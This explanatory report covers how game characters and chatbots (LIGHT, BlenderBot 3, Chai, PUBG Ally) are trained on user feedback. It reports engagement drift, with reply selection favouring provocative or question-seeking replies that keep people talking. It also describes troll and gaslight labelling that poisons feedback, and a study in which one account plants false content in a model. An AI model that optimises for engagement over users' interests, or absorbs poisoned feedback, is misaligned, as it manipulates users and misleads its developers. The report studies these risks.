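The most skilled players therefore succeeded more and came back more, but this made the game worse for everyone else. It was important to look at each skill group separately, because a designer who listened only to the most skilled players would have kept the looser version.

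Activision argues that even the top players would eventually lose out. When weaker players leave, those just above them become the weakest and start losing more, so they leave too. The company expects that removing skill from matchmaking entirely would make player numbers fall rapidly within a few months. This is a forecast, since the test lasted a month and only loosened the limits. Activision also describes the change in return rates during the test as small, but says such losses compound. Groups of friends can include players from both halves of the experiment, which makes the two halves harder to compare.

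Other tests support this. When Activision protected only the bottom 25% of players and loosened matching for everyone else, player numbers and hours played still fell within two weeks. Tighter matching reduced quitting for 90% of players but made things worse for the highly skilled, and Activision did not adopt it. A system that only minimised the number of people quitting might well have adopted it. Activision chose a compromise, which leaves some room for human judgement about who should be worse off.

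Some players want a separate option without skill matching. Activision responds in *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) that low- and medium-skill players would probably avoid it, leaving highly skilled players to face one another.

### Whether coming back means enjoyment

Activision accepts that it can't measure fun directly, so it relies on how long people keep playing, how often they leave matches, match results and surveys. It says that people who quit more tend to report less fun. One-sided matches show the same relationship. On this view, returning to a game reflects a player's judgement of it, and a company that keeps players is usually giving them something they like. In the role-playing game LIGHT, whether players continued also showed a difference that didn't appear in paid raters' fun scores.

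Critics distrust both the purpose of skill-based matchmaking (SBMM) and the way Activision tested it. Insider Gaming's *Activision Just Released An SBMM Bible That Reveals All* describes SBMM as a way to keep people playing as long as possible, and TweakTown's *Activision ran a secret experiment with 50% of Call of Duty's players* concludes that its whole purpose is to get players to return. PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players* objects that players did not know about the test. It also makes a case for looser matching, which would give players a wider range of matches, including some they win easily and some they lose badly.

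In the *Call of Duty* results, most players stayed longer when matches were closer, which doesn't support the claim that training for retention must produce unfair games. But this depended on the players and the game. In the example with Ana and Carl, the lowest rate of quitting required unfair matches, and nothing in the objective would have shown the designer that they were unfair.

A log of return visits doesn't record why people returned. Someone might come back because the last match was exciting, because their friends were online or because they find it hard to stop. The link between quitting and reported fun could also weaken once a system is optimised to reduce quitting. In ordinary play, people who stay after a win have often had a good game. But if the matchmaker supplies an easy win just when someone is about to leave, that person may stay without having enjoyed the match any more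 than usual. This would be engagement drift in the choice of opponents. Companies later took a similar risk when they trained chat characters to make conversations longer.

For the 2024 test, Activision reports behaviour and match results, and argues that these reflect fun because of an earlier link between such measures and surveys. A stronger test would ask players in both groups how much they enjoyed themselves and whether they had played more than they wanted to.

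### Losing on purpose

Matching weaker players with weaker opponents gives players a reason to play badly on purpose, which they call *reverse boosting*. This is a form of feedback manipulation, and to do it players only need to know that losing leads to easier games.

*Call of Duty* compares each player's performance in a match with that of everyone else in it, then adjusts the player's skill rating. Less likely results lead to larger adjustments. This helps the rating catch up quickly when a player improves, but a strong player who deliberately plays very badly should also drop a long way in one match.

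Activision tries to counter deliberate losing by choosing a measure of performance that is hard to fake. It explains why some obvious choices fail. Suppose a player kills ten opponents and dies five times, for a ratio of 2. If the rating divides kills by all deaths, the player can blow themselves up 15 times and reduce the ratio to 0.5. If it counts only deaths caused by enemies, the ratio stays at 2, but the player can still stand in the open and let enemies kill them 15 times, which also reduces it to 0.5. The revised ratio also treats ten kills over a full match the same as ten in the last minute. Activision says it keeps revising its measures for each type of match to make them harder to manipulate, but it doesn't publish how much deliberate losing remains.

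Ignoring self-inflicted deaths makes cheating slower and more tedious, which may be enough to discourage most people. A rating that changes slowly is harder to manipulate, but it also takes longer to help a player who is really struggling.

Players could also exploit engagement-optimised matchmaking. Ana got an easy opponent because she had lost twice, even though the system had rated her as strong. A player who noticed this could deliberately lose two games to get an easy third, and even a perfectly accurate skill rating would not prevent it.

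### PUBG Ally and Sony's patent application

More recent projects use players' reactions to tune the characters themselves. PUBG Ally, Krafton's talking teammate for the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, was open to the public for about two weeks from 17 June 2026. A small language model on the player's computer interprets speech and decides what to do, while a conventional program handles movement and aiming.

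Before the release, Krafton rented whole internet cafés and recruited more than 1,000 people to play about 40,000 matches with development versions of the AI teammate, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. The company kept replacing the teammate with improved versions, which gave it on-policy data from real players, though in a test it had organised.

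Krafton first judged versions of Ally with a weighted score of its speech and actions. Testers' rankings differed considerably from what the score predicted, so the company released several versions with each update and adjusted the weights to match what players valued. 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, quotes Krafton's head of game AI research as saying that players dislike bots that are too good, and that the company was developing Ally at a range of skill levels.

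Krafton's developers told NVIDIA, which supplied some of Ally's software, that they also used surveys and A/B tests to choose between models and guide further tuning. They explained how they used a larger model to train the small one on knowledge of the game, but not how players' feedback affected the training. The feedback may have supplied rewards or examples to imitate, or it may only have helped people decide what to change.

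Ally can also seem to learn during play because it stores a profile of a player's preferences and consults it in later matches. After one player asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, it did so from the next match onwards without being asked, but the language model itself had not changed. Krafton says that Ally doesn't learn or evolve on its own in real time. Inven Global reports that the company planned to use data and feedback from the public trial to improve Ally. If the improvements included retraining the model, that would be *deployment-time training*, in which a developer updates a released model on signals from its own users. Krafton has not disclosed any such retraining.

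Sony's proposal is at a much earlier stage. The company applied on 31 March 2025 for a patent on characters that adapt to players, and the application became public on 1 October 2026. GamesRadar+'s *New Sony patent proposes using AI to alter boss fights* quotes Sony's plans to record how quickly players react, how often they dodge or block successfully, and which of a boss's attacks they avoid. A machine-learning model would use this information to generate the behaviour of bosses and other characters. Kicevski (2026), in *Sony's AI Patent Could Let Bosses Learn Your Tactics*, adds that the model could do this before, during or after play.

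Most of these measurements record how a player fights and give little indication of whether they enjoyed it. *その戦法、ボスに読まれるかも？* (松本, 2026) also lists the number of retries before a player succeeds, but a player might try a boss 20 times out of determination, enjoyment or irritation. Kicevski warns that a boss that keeps adapting could make its patterns harder to learn and a win less satisfying. A company may also never build an idea it applies to patent. This application names no game or release date, and Sony has not disclosed a live system that learns from players in this way.

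## Game characters retrained on players' conversations, 2020–2022

Krafton has not explained how players' feedback affected Ally's training, but researchers at Facebook (now Meta) published details of an earlier attempt. For the role-playing game LIGHT, they trained characters on what players had typed, then released the new versions to the next players. The same group later tried to learn from users of the general chatbot BlenderBot 3, many of whom were much less cooperative than LIGHT's players.

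### How LIGHT collected its training data

Paid crowdworkers wrote the world of LIGHT. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019) reports 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters, all described in ordinary text. Crowdworkers also role-played these characters in pairs, which gave the researchers about 111,000 lines for training their first models.

The public game ran on Facebook Messenger. It gave the player and the model each a character with a short backstory and put both characters in the same place. After each had spoken six times, the player could move to a new location, wait for someone else to arrive, start again with two new characters, or stop.

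The game gave stars to each line a player wrote. A model ranked the line against thousands of others by how well it fitted the conversation. A line in the top 2,000 earned two stars, one in the top 1,000 earned three and one in the top 100 earned four. The stars counted towards a leaderboard and badges showing characters from the game. This scoring gave players a reason to stay in character, but it also rewarded them for writing lines the model could already predict.

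The researchers trained the characters on lines written by players, not on ratings. They split each conversation into pairs, each containing a line and everything said before it, and kept only the pairs in which the player had written the line. Suppose a blacksmith played by the model mistakenly offers to buy a knight's horse, and the player replies, "I came for a sword, and the horse is not for sale." The player's line becomes the correct reply to the blacksmith's mistake. The researchers assumed that someone who is enjoying the game will reply sensibly even when the character doesn't.

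To test the choice to train on players' lines, the researchers trained another model on the characters' lines from the same conversations. That model picked the right next line in 74% of players' conversations, compared with 86% for the model trained on players' lines.

Training a character to imitate players avoids some of the problems with reward. Players don't vote, so the researchers don't have to work out which line a thumbs-up was for, and the character can't gain by flattering players just before a vote. But imitation works only when both sides of the conversation are doing the same job. A character playing a knight can learn from players who speak as knights, but an assistant that copied its users would learn to make requests instead of answering them.

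### Three rounds of retraining

In the first round, players met models trained only on the crowdworkers' dialogues. The researchers added 50,982 lines from players to the training data for the second round and another 180,010 for the third. When they froze the data, the training set held 41,131 conversations, about three for each of the game's 13,188 players.

In the main test, a model read a real conversation and had to pick, from 20 possible next lines, the one the person had actually written. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

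| Round | Training data | Accuracy on players' conversations | Accuracy on crowdworkers' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crowdworkers' dialogues | 81.61% | 87.12% |
| 2 | The same, plus 50,982 players' lines | 84.60% | 87.65% |
| 3 | The same, plus 180,010 more | 87.63% | 87.72% |

Accuracy rose by six points on players' conversations but by only 0.6 on crowdworkers'. The first models, trained on crowdworkers' conversations, were noticeably less accurate on players' conversations, and the new data closed that gap. Some of the third-round models' improvement may come from the test's design, because all the test conversations took place in the second round and only those models had trained on other conversations from that round.

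Players' lines were also more useful for training than crowdworkers' lines. With equal amounts of data, models trained on players' lines reached 83.59%, compared with 80.63% for models trained on crowdworkers' lines. Training on all the players' data gave 85.95%, and mixing the two sources gave 87.2%. Shuster and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

*Dialogue in the Wild* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, reports a cost per line of about a fifth of that of crowd work. A footnote explains that this is the cost of advertising divided by all 462,000 lines in the new conversations. The characters produced half of those lines, so each line written by a person cost closer to two fifths of the crowdworkers' price. The figure also leaves out the cost of the crowdworkers' original dialogues, which were needed to create the characters.

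The researchers then checked whether they should discard the worst role-playing. They sorted conversations by star score and trained models on 10,000 lines from each level, in addition to the crowdworkers' data. Higher-scoring conversations produced more accurate models, but the test used only finished conversations in which the player had earned at least nine stars, so it favoured similar training data. Low-scoring conversations were still useful for training, at least in a game where few players were trying to do damage. Removing conversations that scored below six stars lowered accuracy from 87.06% to 86.69%, and removing those below nine lowered it to 85.38%.

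### The continue rate

Accuracy measures how well a model predicts what a player would say. The researchers measured whether players liked talking to a model by its *continue rate*, the share of conversations after which the player went on to another. The game picked a model at random for each conversation, so differences in the continue rate should reflect differences between the models rather than between their players.

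Continue rates ranged from 68% to 75%. Averaged over several versions, the changes that the researchers tested had these effects:

| Change | Effect on the continue rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training on players' lines as well as crowdworkers' | +1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Training the model not to repeat earlier lines | +2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Adjusting how generic or specific its replies were | +2.5 ± 1.1 |
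| Using a model seven times as large | −3.2 ± 0.7 |

If every conversation has the same chance of leading to another, a continue rate of 73% gives an average of 1 / (1 − 0.73) = 3.7 conversations per player. Raising the rate by 1.3 percentage points increases the average to 3.9, and lowering it by 3.2 points reduces it to 3.3. The 1.3-point gain from training on players' data would therefore mean about 5% more conversations per player.

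This gain is evidence that retraining improved the game for players, but it's small, and its margin of error is more than half its size. It also comes from the second round, when the models had been trained on only the first 50,982 lines, so it doesn't show how much the much larger third batch helped players. A change to the menu had a bigger effect. When the researchers replaced the single option at the end of a conversation with several, the continue rate rose by 3.3 points with the same model. A designer who watched only the continue rate could easily mistake a better menu for a better character, so the researchers compared models only within the same batch.

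The larger model lost players despite doing better on the automatic tests. Crowdworkers who talked with both models marked these problems:

| Problem | Small model, share of lines | Large model, share of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong character or place | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Off topic | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Contradiction | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Repetitive or boring | 2.1% | 5.3% |

The large model's lines were also two words shorter on average. Shuster and colleagues suggest that players will forgive a mistake from a character who is fun to talk to, but have no reason to stay with a dull one. The large model would have come out ahead on the accuracy test and on an error count that treated all four problems alike.

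The researchers used the continue rate to compare finished models, not to train the characters, which limits engagement drift. Choosing the best of nine versions by continue rate still favors characters that keep people talking, but much less than rewarding every reply for prolonging the game would.

### How players' tastes entered the data

Besides "stab", "smiles" and "quest", players used other words related to violence, affection and adventure more often than crowdworkers did. "Dagger" and "kiss" were each 6.1 times as frequent as in the crowdworkers' dialogues, and "nods" was 10.9 times as frequent. Slang increased most, with "ur" 93 times as frequent. "Peasant", "fields", "farm" and "crops" appeared about half as often. Shuster and colleagues conclude that players want excitement, while people who are paid to talk will discuss last year's harvest or taxes.

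Part of the difference may come from how people entered their lines. The crowdworkers' sessions included actions and gestures as well as speech, while the game was a chat, so players may have typed "smiles" where a crowdworker would have used a gesture. This wouldn't explain the slang or the absence of farms.

The audience was also far from a random sample. The researchers advertised first to people interested in online gaming and role-playing, and then to "lookalike audiences" who resembled those who had already engaged with the game. The players who enjoyed it most then supplied the most training data. Someone who plays 20 conversations contributes about 120 lines, while someone who leaves after the first contributes six. LIGHT's models learned from everyone's lines in one pool, whereas Cobot had limited each person's influence by learning from each user separately.

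If the characters became more dramatic as a result, players who wanted to talk about the harvest would have had less reason to come back, and the next batch of data would have contained even fewer of their conversations. The study doesn't compare the players' language from one round to the next, so it can't show whether this happened. This may not matter much for a fantasy game, because people who like quests are the right audience. It matters more when the data are used to train models for a wider audience. Meta later included the players' lines among some twenty datasets for training BlenderBot 3, which was meant for any adult in the United States.

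### The case for willing players

When it released an earlier research game on Messenger, Meta AI (2020) argued that fixed dialogue datasets can differ greatly from the conditions in which people use an agent, and that real progress requires live interaction. Shuster and colleagues add that people paid to talk may not have the kinds of conversation that users want.

The researchers also expected the process to reinforce itself, because a better character keeps people playing, which produces more data for the same advertising and makes the next character better. Poor characters cost more to test because players leave sooner, which the researchers thought was fair to the players. The continue rates are consistent with this argument, but at 5% more conversation per player, the effect would build slowly. The stronger evidence for learning from willing players is how much more accurate the models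 became at predicting them. Players agreed to the public release of their conversations, which other researchers can get from ParlAI's *LIGHT* project page.

### Why the characters used vetted replies

The characters that players met were *retrieval models*, which choose the most suitable reply from a fixed list. The researchers filtered the entire list for offensive language before anyone saw it. They also trained models that write new replies, but tested these only on recorded conversations.

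Characters could only choose replies from a vetted list, which limited what a malicious player could achieve. Bad training data might lead a character to choose an odd reply, but not one outside the list. The protection was incomplete, because an innocent line such as "I quite agree" becomes offensive when it follows an offensive remark. The researchers also ran a safety classifier, a program that labels messages as safe or unsafe, on both the players' and the characters' messages.

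The game's setting made threats less of a problem, because a thief in a tavern who threatens to steal someone's money is part of the story, whereas a digital assistant that makes the same threat to its user is alarming. Telling players to play a role and giving them stars for doing it well also kept most of them well behaved. A chatbot that speaks as itself and generates its own sentences has neither protection.

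### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that could search the internet and remember facts about the person it was talking to. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the website asked whether the message was off topic, nonsensical, rude or spam, and the chatbot apologised. The model did not learn during conversations. The researchers planned to collect the data, retrain the model in large batches and release the results.

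The BlenderBot team expected trouble from hostile users and cited Microsoft's experimental chatbot Tay as a warning. Microsoft had apologized for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets," as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* analyses 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 60,128 conversations met that test. Crowdworkers then judged samples of messages from both groups:

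| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Good messages from people | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Good messages from the chatbot | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Inappropriate messages from people | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Inappropriate messages from the chatbot | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Publicity seems to have made this worse. In a small advertising test before the launch, people were much less hostile and said far less about divisive politics. After the press and social media covered the chatbot, many conversations turned to political arguments, Meta and its chief executive. The same program can therefore attract very different feedback depending on who hears about it.

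Rude users could still give honest feedback. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked and 76.6% of those with no rating. In standard conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes were less informative in adversarial conversations, but the liked messages were still better on average than the unrated ones.

Honest people also disagree, which makes trolls harder to find. In an early check, crowdworkers agreed with only 70% of users' likes. But three crowdworkers judged each message, and a single dislike counted as disagreement. If each crowdworker would object to a good message 10% of the time, at least one of the three would object 27% of the time. That could produce nearly all the disagreement without any trolls. In the later analysis, which used majority vote, crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the messages users had liked.

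### Judging messages and judging users

Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of filtering out bad feedback. They took messages from crowdworkers and simulated the helpers and trolls who labelled them safe or unsafe, so that they would know who was lying. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user.

The methods that judge each message start with a cross-check. The program divides the data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares the classifier's predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. It repeats this for every part, removes the messages where the classifier and the user disagree, and trains a final classifier on the rest.

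Judging users adds up the same disagreements by person. In the strictest version, the program discards everything from anyone whose labels disagree with the classifier too often. Another version removes the worst users and then the suspicious messages from everybody else. A third gives every message a score that depends partly on its author's record:

score = αf + (1 − α)g

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over that user's other messages, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the program removes any message that scores below 0.5. A helper and a troll each submit a message with an f of 0.4, so a filter that used only f would remove both. If the helper's other messages average 0.9 and the troll's average 0.2, the scores are 0.65 and 0.3, and the program removes only the troll's message.

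The table gives the final classifier's error rate, where 50% is no better than chance. Ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time, lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, and gaslight trolls label subtle abuse as safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half lazy trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
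| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Score with the user's record | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing whole users worked worse than removing individual messages, because these trolls labelled some messages correctly and removing a user by mistake discarded about ten messages at once. Combining the two methods worked best against ordinary trolls, catching 83% of their bad labels, although nearly half of the messages it removed were good. When everyone was honest, filtering added at most two points to the error rate, so it is a low-risk precaution.

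No filter in the table worked against the gaslight trolls. The cross-check relies on a classifier trained on users' labels, and subtle abuse is always labelled safe in that training data, so the classifier tends to label it safe too. When the program judged messages one at a time, it caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it removed were correctly labelled.

Ju and colleagues also tried the scoring method on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It found poor messages more reliably than a filter that ignored the sender, which supports the idea that bad behaviour clusters in particular people. The result is weaker evidence about false feedback, because the messages had no user labels and the task was to find bad messages, not false thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers also used a safety classifier trained on other data, so trolls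 in the deployment could not corrupt it.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single account can plant lasting false content in a language model through ordinary, honest-looking feedback.

### What the public deployment taught the chatbot

The researchers first tried the methods on a small version of BlenderBot 3. Copying users had worked so well in LIGHT, but adding everything people had typed to this model's training data lowered the share of its replies that a reward model rated as good from 83% to 79%. Many of the users' messages were poor, and even the good ones were often requests that a chatbot shouldn't make.

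Thumbs ratings were more useful, but only when used to train a reward model. Users had rated under 5% of the chatbot's messages. When the researchers trained the chatbot directly on those ratings, the share of good replies rose only to 85%, and its replies became less like ones that experts had written. When they instead used the ratings to train a reward model, which then labeled all the chatbot's messages, the share reached 89.5%. The reward model filled in the missing ratings and corrected some of the mistaken ones.

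Filtering out unreliable users raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. Combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The test favours the model trained on crowdworkers' labels, because other crowdworkers labelled the test messages. A model that learned users' preferences perfectly would still have been marked wrong wherever the two groups differed. Still, the results suggest that a modest amount of paid labelling can improve accuracy more than filtering out unreliable users.

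For the full-sized model, BlenderBot 3x, the researchers combined users' ratings with crowdworkers' labels. They dropped liked messages from conversations in which the user had produced unsafe ones. They then trained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, and repeated the process on its new replies. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original model's replies good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds of training.

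Members of the public also preferred the new model overall. They liked 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% of the old model's, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They complained slightly more often about nonsense and repetition from the new model, although crowdworkers found less of both. The numbers are small, so this may be due to chance.

Training the chatbot on the reward model's labels of general approval did not make it safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small model's share of safe replies fell from 64.2% before this training to 59.8% afterwards. The researchers think the reward model measured too many qualities besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled as good were unsafe.

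A thumbs-down marked a message as bad but didn't show the model what to say instead. The researchers had to teach safety separately, by taking conversations in which the chatbot had said something unsafe and replacing its message with a polite attempt to change the subject. This raised the share of safe replies above 99%, but when the replacement was always the same sentence, the chatbot used it in harmless conversations too, and the share of good replies fell to 40%. Varying the wording and adding examples of when not to change the subject brought that share back to 90%, with almost no loss of safety.

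### Learning whom to trust

Ju and colleagues also tried reversing suspicious labels one message at a time, which lowered the error rate against ordinary trolls from 31% to 23%. But their methods for judging users could only keep or discard feedback. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, reverse the feedback of anyone who is consistently wrong, as Erskine and colleagues did with feedback on single actions. The program learns a trust value t for each person at the same time as it learns the reward model:

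P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with t added. If clip 1's predicted reward is one point higher than clip 2's, a person with a trust of 1 should choose it 73% of the time. Someone with a trust of 0 chooses at random, so their answers have no effect. Someone with a trust of −1 should choose it only 27% of the time, so the program counts that person's choice of clip 2 as evidence for clip 1.

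The method's formula gives exactly the same predictions if every reward and every person's trust is reversed, so the program could train the agent to do the opposite of what honest people want. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues rely on there being more reliable people than hostile ones. When there were, the program chose the correct version over the reversed one in about 99% of synthetic tests, and it trained better agents than several existing methods on four simulated control tasks. Hostile people were a minority in BlenderBot 3's conversations, but a coordinated group could become the majority of those who give feedback.

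Any program also needs a person's track record to assess them. Someone who gives two ratings and leaves has almost none, and a troll can start over with a new account.

Similar methods have been applied to language models. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly estimates which labels are correct and how reliable each labeler is, then gives doubtful labels less weight in training. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of trustworthy labels to correct a larger, noisy set, a kind of outside help the filters lacked against gaslight trolls. On a safety dataset, adding clean labels maintained or improved results when the noise ratio was between 5% and 15%, but made little difference at 20%, because at that level the noisy data was the main problem.

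Meta has become more cautious about signals from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's later chat characters, reports that models of users' reactions were unsuitable for direct optimisation, so the developers used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

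## Chat characters optimised for longer conversations, 2023 onwards

The makers of LIGHT used the continue rate only to compare finished characters. Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction, used similar signals to choose each reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the method and reports tests on the app's users.

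The characters ran on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The company fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because models trained on ordinary conversations gave bland replies. It then kept the language model unchanged and trained a separate, smaller reward model to predict how users would react.

### Labels from replies, retries and stars

Hiring people to label replies is slow and expensive, and Chai Research adds that raters find it harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate. The company therefore took its labels from users' behaviour.

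The first label counted a reply as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K set to 2, a conversation containing 11 replies, about the average on the app, yields nine good labels and two bad ones. The second label counted a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get another version of it. The third was a rating of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

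Users' behaviour supplied far more labels than their ratings did. By the company's count, the app sent more than 70 million replies a day, which led to about 14 million retries, 6 million conversation endings and 700,000 star ratings.

The first label has a weakness, because it marks the last reply in a conversation as bad regardless of its content. If a user says it's late and the character wishes them good night, that reply counts as a failure, though asking another question might have counted as a success.

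Retries are ambiguous too. MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, observed that its users retry mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession, and continue until they get the version they want. A retry may therefore be a sign that the scene matters to the user, even if the first version was good. Star ratings had a different problem, since 84% of those on Chai were the maximum of four.

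### Choosing the best of several replies

When a user sends a message, the language model drafts N replies. The reward model scores each draft, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. This is called *best-of-N selection*. Chai normally used four drafts.

Suppose a user tells a detective character that they have found a key under the floorboards. The scores below are invented:

| Draft reply | Chance that the user keeps talking | Chance of no retry | Chance of both |
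|---|---|---|---|
| "Good work. Keep it somewhere safe." | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| "Put it back. I know whose key that is." | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| "I'll tell you what it opens, for a price." | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| "I am fond of breakfast." | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A reward model trained on whether people keep talking would select the third reply, one trained on retries would select the first, and one trained on both would select the second. None of them would select the nonsensical reply about breakfast.

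Generating more drafts tends to raise the best score from the reward model, but each extra draft adds less than the last. If a draft's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of N drafts scores N/(N + 1) on average, which is 0.80 for four drafts and 0.94 for 16. In Chai's tests, conversations were 6.9% longer with eight drafts than with four, and 13.6% longer with 16. Extra drafts also cost money and take time. When the company added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

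Selection limits how far a character can drift, because the app can only send replies the language model was already fairly likely to write. But Irvine and colleagues also planned to fine-tune the language model on users' latest conversations, refit the reward model and repeat the cycle, which would let small changes accumulate.

### Longer conversations and return visits

The company randomly assigned users to the plain chatbot or to one with a reward model, then compared the average number of messages people sent per conversation. Tests usually lasted 12 hours. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether people kept talking made conversations 51% longer, and one that predicted retries made them 21% longer.

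Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times as large added about five. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points), but one trained to predict ratings of three stars or more made conversations 9.8% longer. The reward model seems to have helped more by screening out replies people disliked than by finding ones they loved.

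These comparisons favour the first label, since a model trained to predict whether people keep talking should do well on a test of how long they talk. The company's main goal was retention, which it defined as the share of new users who were active on the 30th day. It therefore ran a 30-day test of three reward models, giving each to a separate group of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
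|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over retries alone could be due to chance, but its lead over the first label is much larger. This result suggests a problem with the company's usual procedure, which tested a system for retention only if it had beaten the previous best on conversation length. A reward model trained only on retries would probably have failed that first stage, even though it raised retention twice as much as the model that lengthened conversations most.

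The paper's summary reports gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention. The version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17% in the same test. The largest gain in length in the detailed results is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a differently tuned chatbot. The retention gain is relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that number to 130.

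Random assignment still makes this strong evidence that choosing replies based on users' reactions changes how much people use a chatbot. The tests measured use, so they don't show whether the characters had become better company or just harder to stop talking to.

### The case for engagement

Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain people, so engagement is the right thing to optimise. Scoring its replies against a reference answer would penalise creative ones, and paid judges are expensive and subjective. People who find a character captivating are likely to talk to it for longer and return more often, and a company can observe both directly.

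Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the rival service Character.AI, similarly distinguished entertainment from information in a16z's *universally accessible intelligence*. He saw no problem with characters making things up, and asked what standard people apply to a comic book.

Unlike a comic book, a conversation with a chatbot has no fixed end and differs for each user. Many users also see their chatbots as more than entertainment. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 51% of the chatbot users surveyed described theirs with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who did not name companionship as their main use, 48% had at least one conversation that resembled companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, in which affection can be part of the story, so the figures do not mean that half of all users had formed a lasting attachment.

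Chai's researchers later wrote in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that retention may not perfectly match what is really of interest. They added another measure, the average time spent per visiting user, reasoning that good conversations hold people's attention for longer.

They used both measures to test a chatbot that picked one of three small language models at random for each reply. Each model's input included the others' earlier replies, so the conversation mixed their styles. The mixture beat each of the three models alone, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, on time spent and retention after 20 days. Variety may explain its lead over the single models. Its lead over GPT-3.5 is harder to attribute to variety, because the small models also had extra training on conversations and used a reward model to choose replies.

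In the 30-day comparison, one of the small models, Vicuna, kept fewer new users than the mixture at first but then lost them more slowly, so a short test would have undervalued it.

Latent Space reports that Chai has since cut its testing cycle from three or four weeks to three or four hours, using a platform where outside developers submit models, and that it was deploying more than 100 models a week for about 1.4 million daily users. A four-hour test cannot measure whether users return on day 30, so decisions made that quickly must depend on an earlier signal. In the 2023 test, the earlier signal ranked the labels in the wrong order.

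### What each signal encourages

Pang and colleagues used the same kind of selection in the BlenderBot experiment that showed engagement drift. They present their study partly as a response to work such as Chai's. The table shows the seven versions of the bot that bear on the choice of signal:

| Signal used to choose replies | Lead over the original bot | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
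|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

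The lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new bot won minus the percentage that the original won.

Training on each of the signals made the bot seek information more often, presumably because asking a question is an easy way to get a reply. Pang and colleagues suggest that provocation also makes people want to reply again. Signals that also took account of the user's mood discouraged provocation, because an angry reply no longer counted as a success.

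The "any reply" signal may also have failed because it contained little information. The classifier gave the original bot's messages an average score of 0.957 out of 1, so it already predicted a reply to nearly all of them. Selection raised the average to 0.999. When drafts' scores differ so little, the choice between them may depend mostly on the classifier's errors.

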